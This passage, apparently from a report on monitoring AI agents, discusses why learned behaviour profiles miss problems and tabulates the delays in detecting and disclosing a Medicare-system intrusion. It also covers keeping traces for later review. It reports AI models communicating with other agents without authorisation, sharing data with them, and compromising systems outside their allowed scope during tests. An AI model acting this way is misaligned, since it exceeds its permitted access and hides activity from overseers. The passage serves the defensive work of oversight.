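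Counting events could have been misleading even with a fixed baseline. In the same kind of retrospective review, OpenAI found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly constant during training, while more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. To detect that rise, the profile would have needed a separate measure for serious cases, and somebody would have had to decide in advance what counted as serious.

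OpenAI also ran these tests without its product safeguards, to measure what the models could do. In early experiments after the attack, it found that using the product version of its coding software and system prompt cut the models' tendency to compromise out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of the baseline. A profile learned from customers' sessions would therefore have been a poor guide to behaviour in these tests, even though the same or closely related models were running in both.

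These difficulties mostly affect learned profiles of what an agent does inside the test. The test's boundary is easier to describe, because even if an agent has no normal number of exploits per hour, it has a list of machines it is allowed to contact, and that list stays the same when the model is changed.

### Where the time went

Detection accounted for only part of the delay in the Medicare case. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, gives dates for what happened after OpenAI's email arrived.

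| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| From the access to OpenAI's discovery | 54 |
| From discovery to OpenAI's email | 30 |
| Until the agency read the email | 1 |
| Until the agency told the Australian Signals Directorate | 4 |
| Until the agency asked OpenAI for details | 7 |
| Until the public announcement | 2 |

Instant detection would have removed the first 54 of these 98 days. The other 44 passed while people decided whom to tell and when. OpenAI sent its email to a public inbox that the agency checked once a day. OpenAI had wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account, and has since said that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Survey answers about how long teams need to investigate an anomaly leave out both the delay before detection and the delay in telling others, because they cover only the time from detection to repair.

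The delay before discovery also determines how long an operator should keep its records. If the invoice agent's operator deleted traces after 30 days, it could not have found an intrusion like this one on day 54. Keeping every argument and result from the 540,000 sessions run since the intrusion would mean storing a lot of sensitive data, including suppliers' bank details. But a reduced record of tools, destinations and times would be enough to show where to look.

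Old traces become more useful as the operator improves its monitor. OpenAI found the Medicare access by examining past activity after learning from another incident what to look for. An operator can routinely run each new rule or detector over stored traces as well as live ones. For the invoice agent, a new rule about payments soon after a change of bank details could turn up a fraud from the previous month while the company's bank still has some chance of recovering the money.
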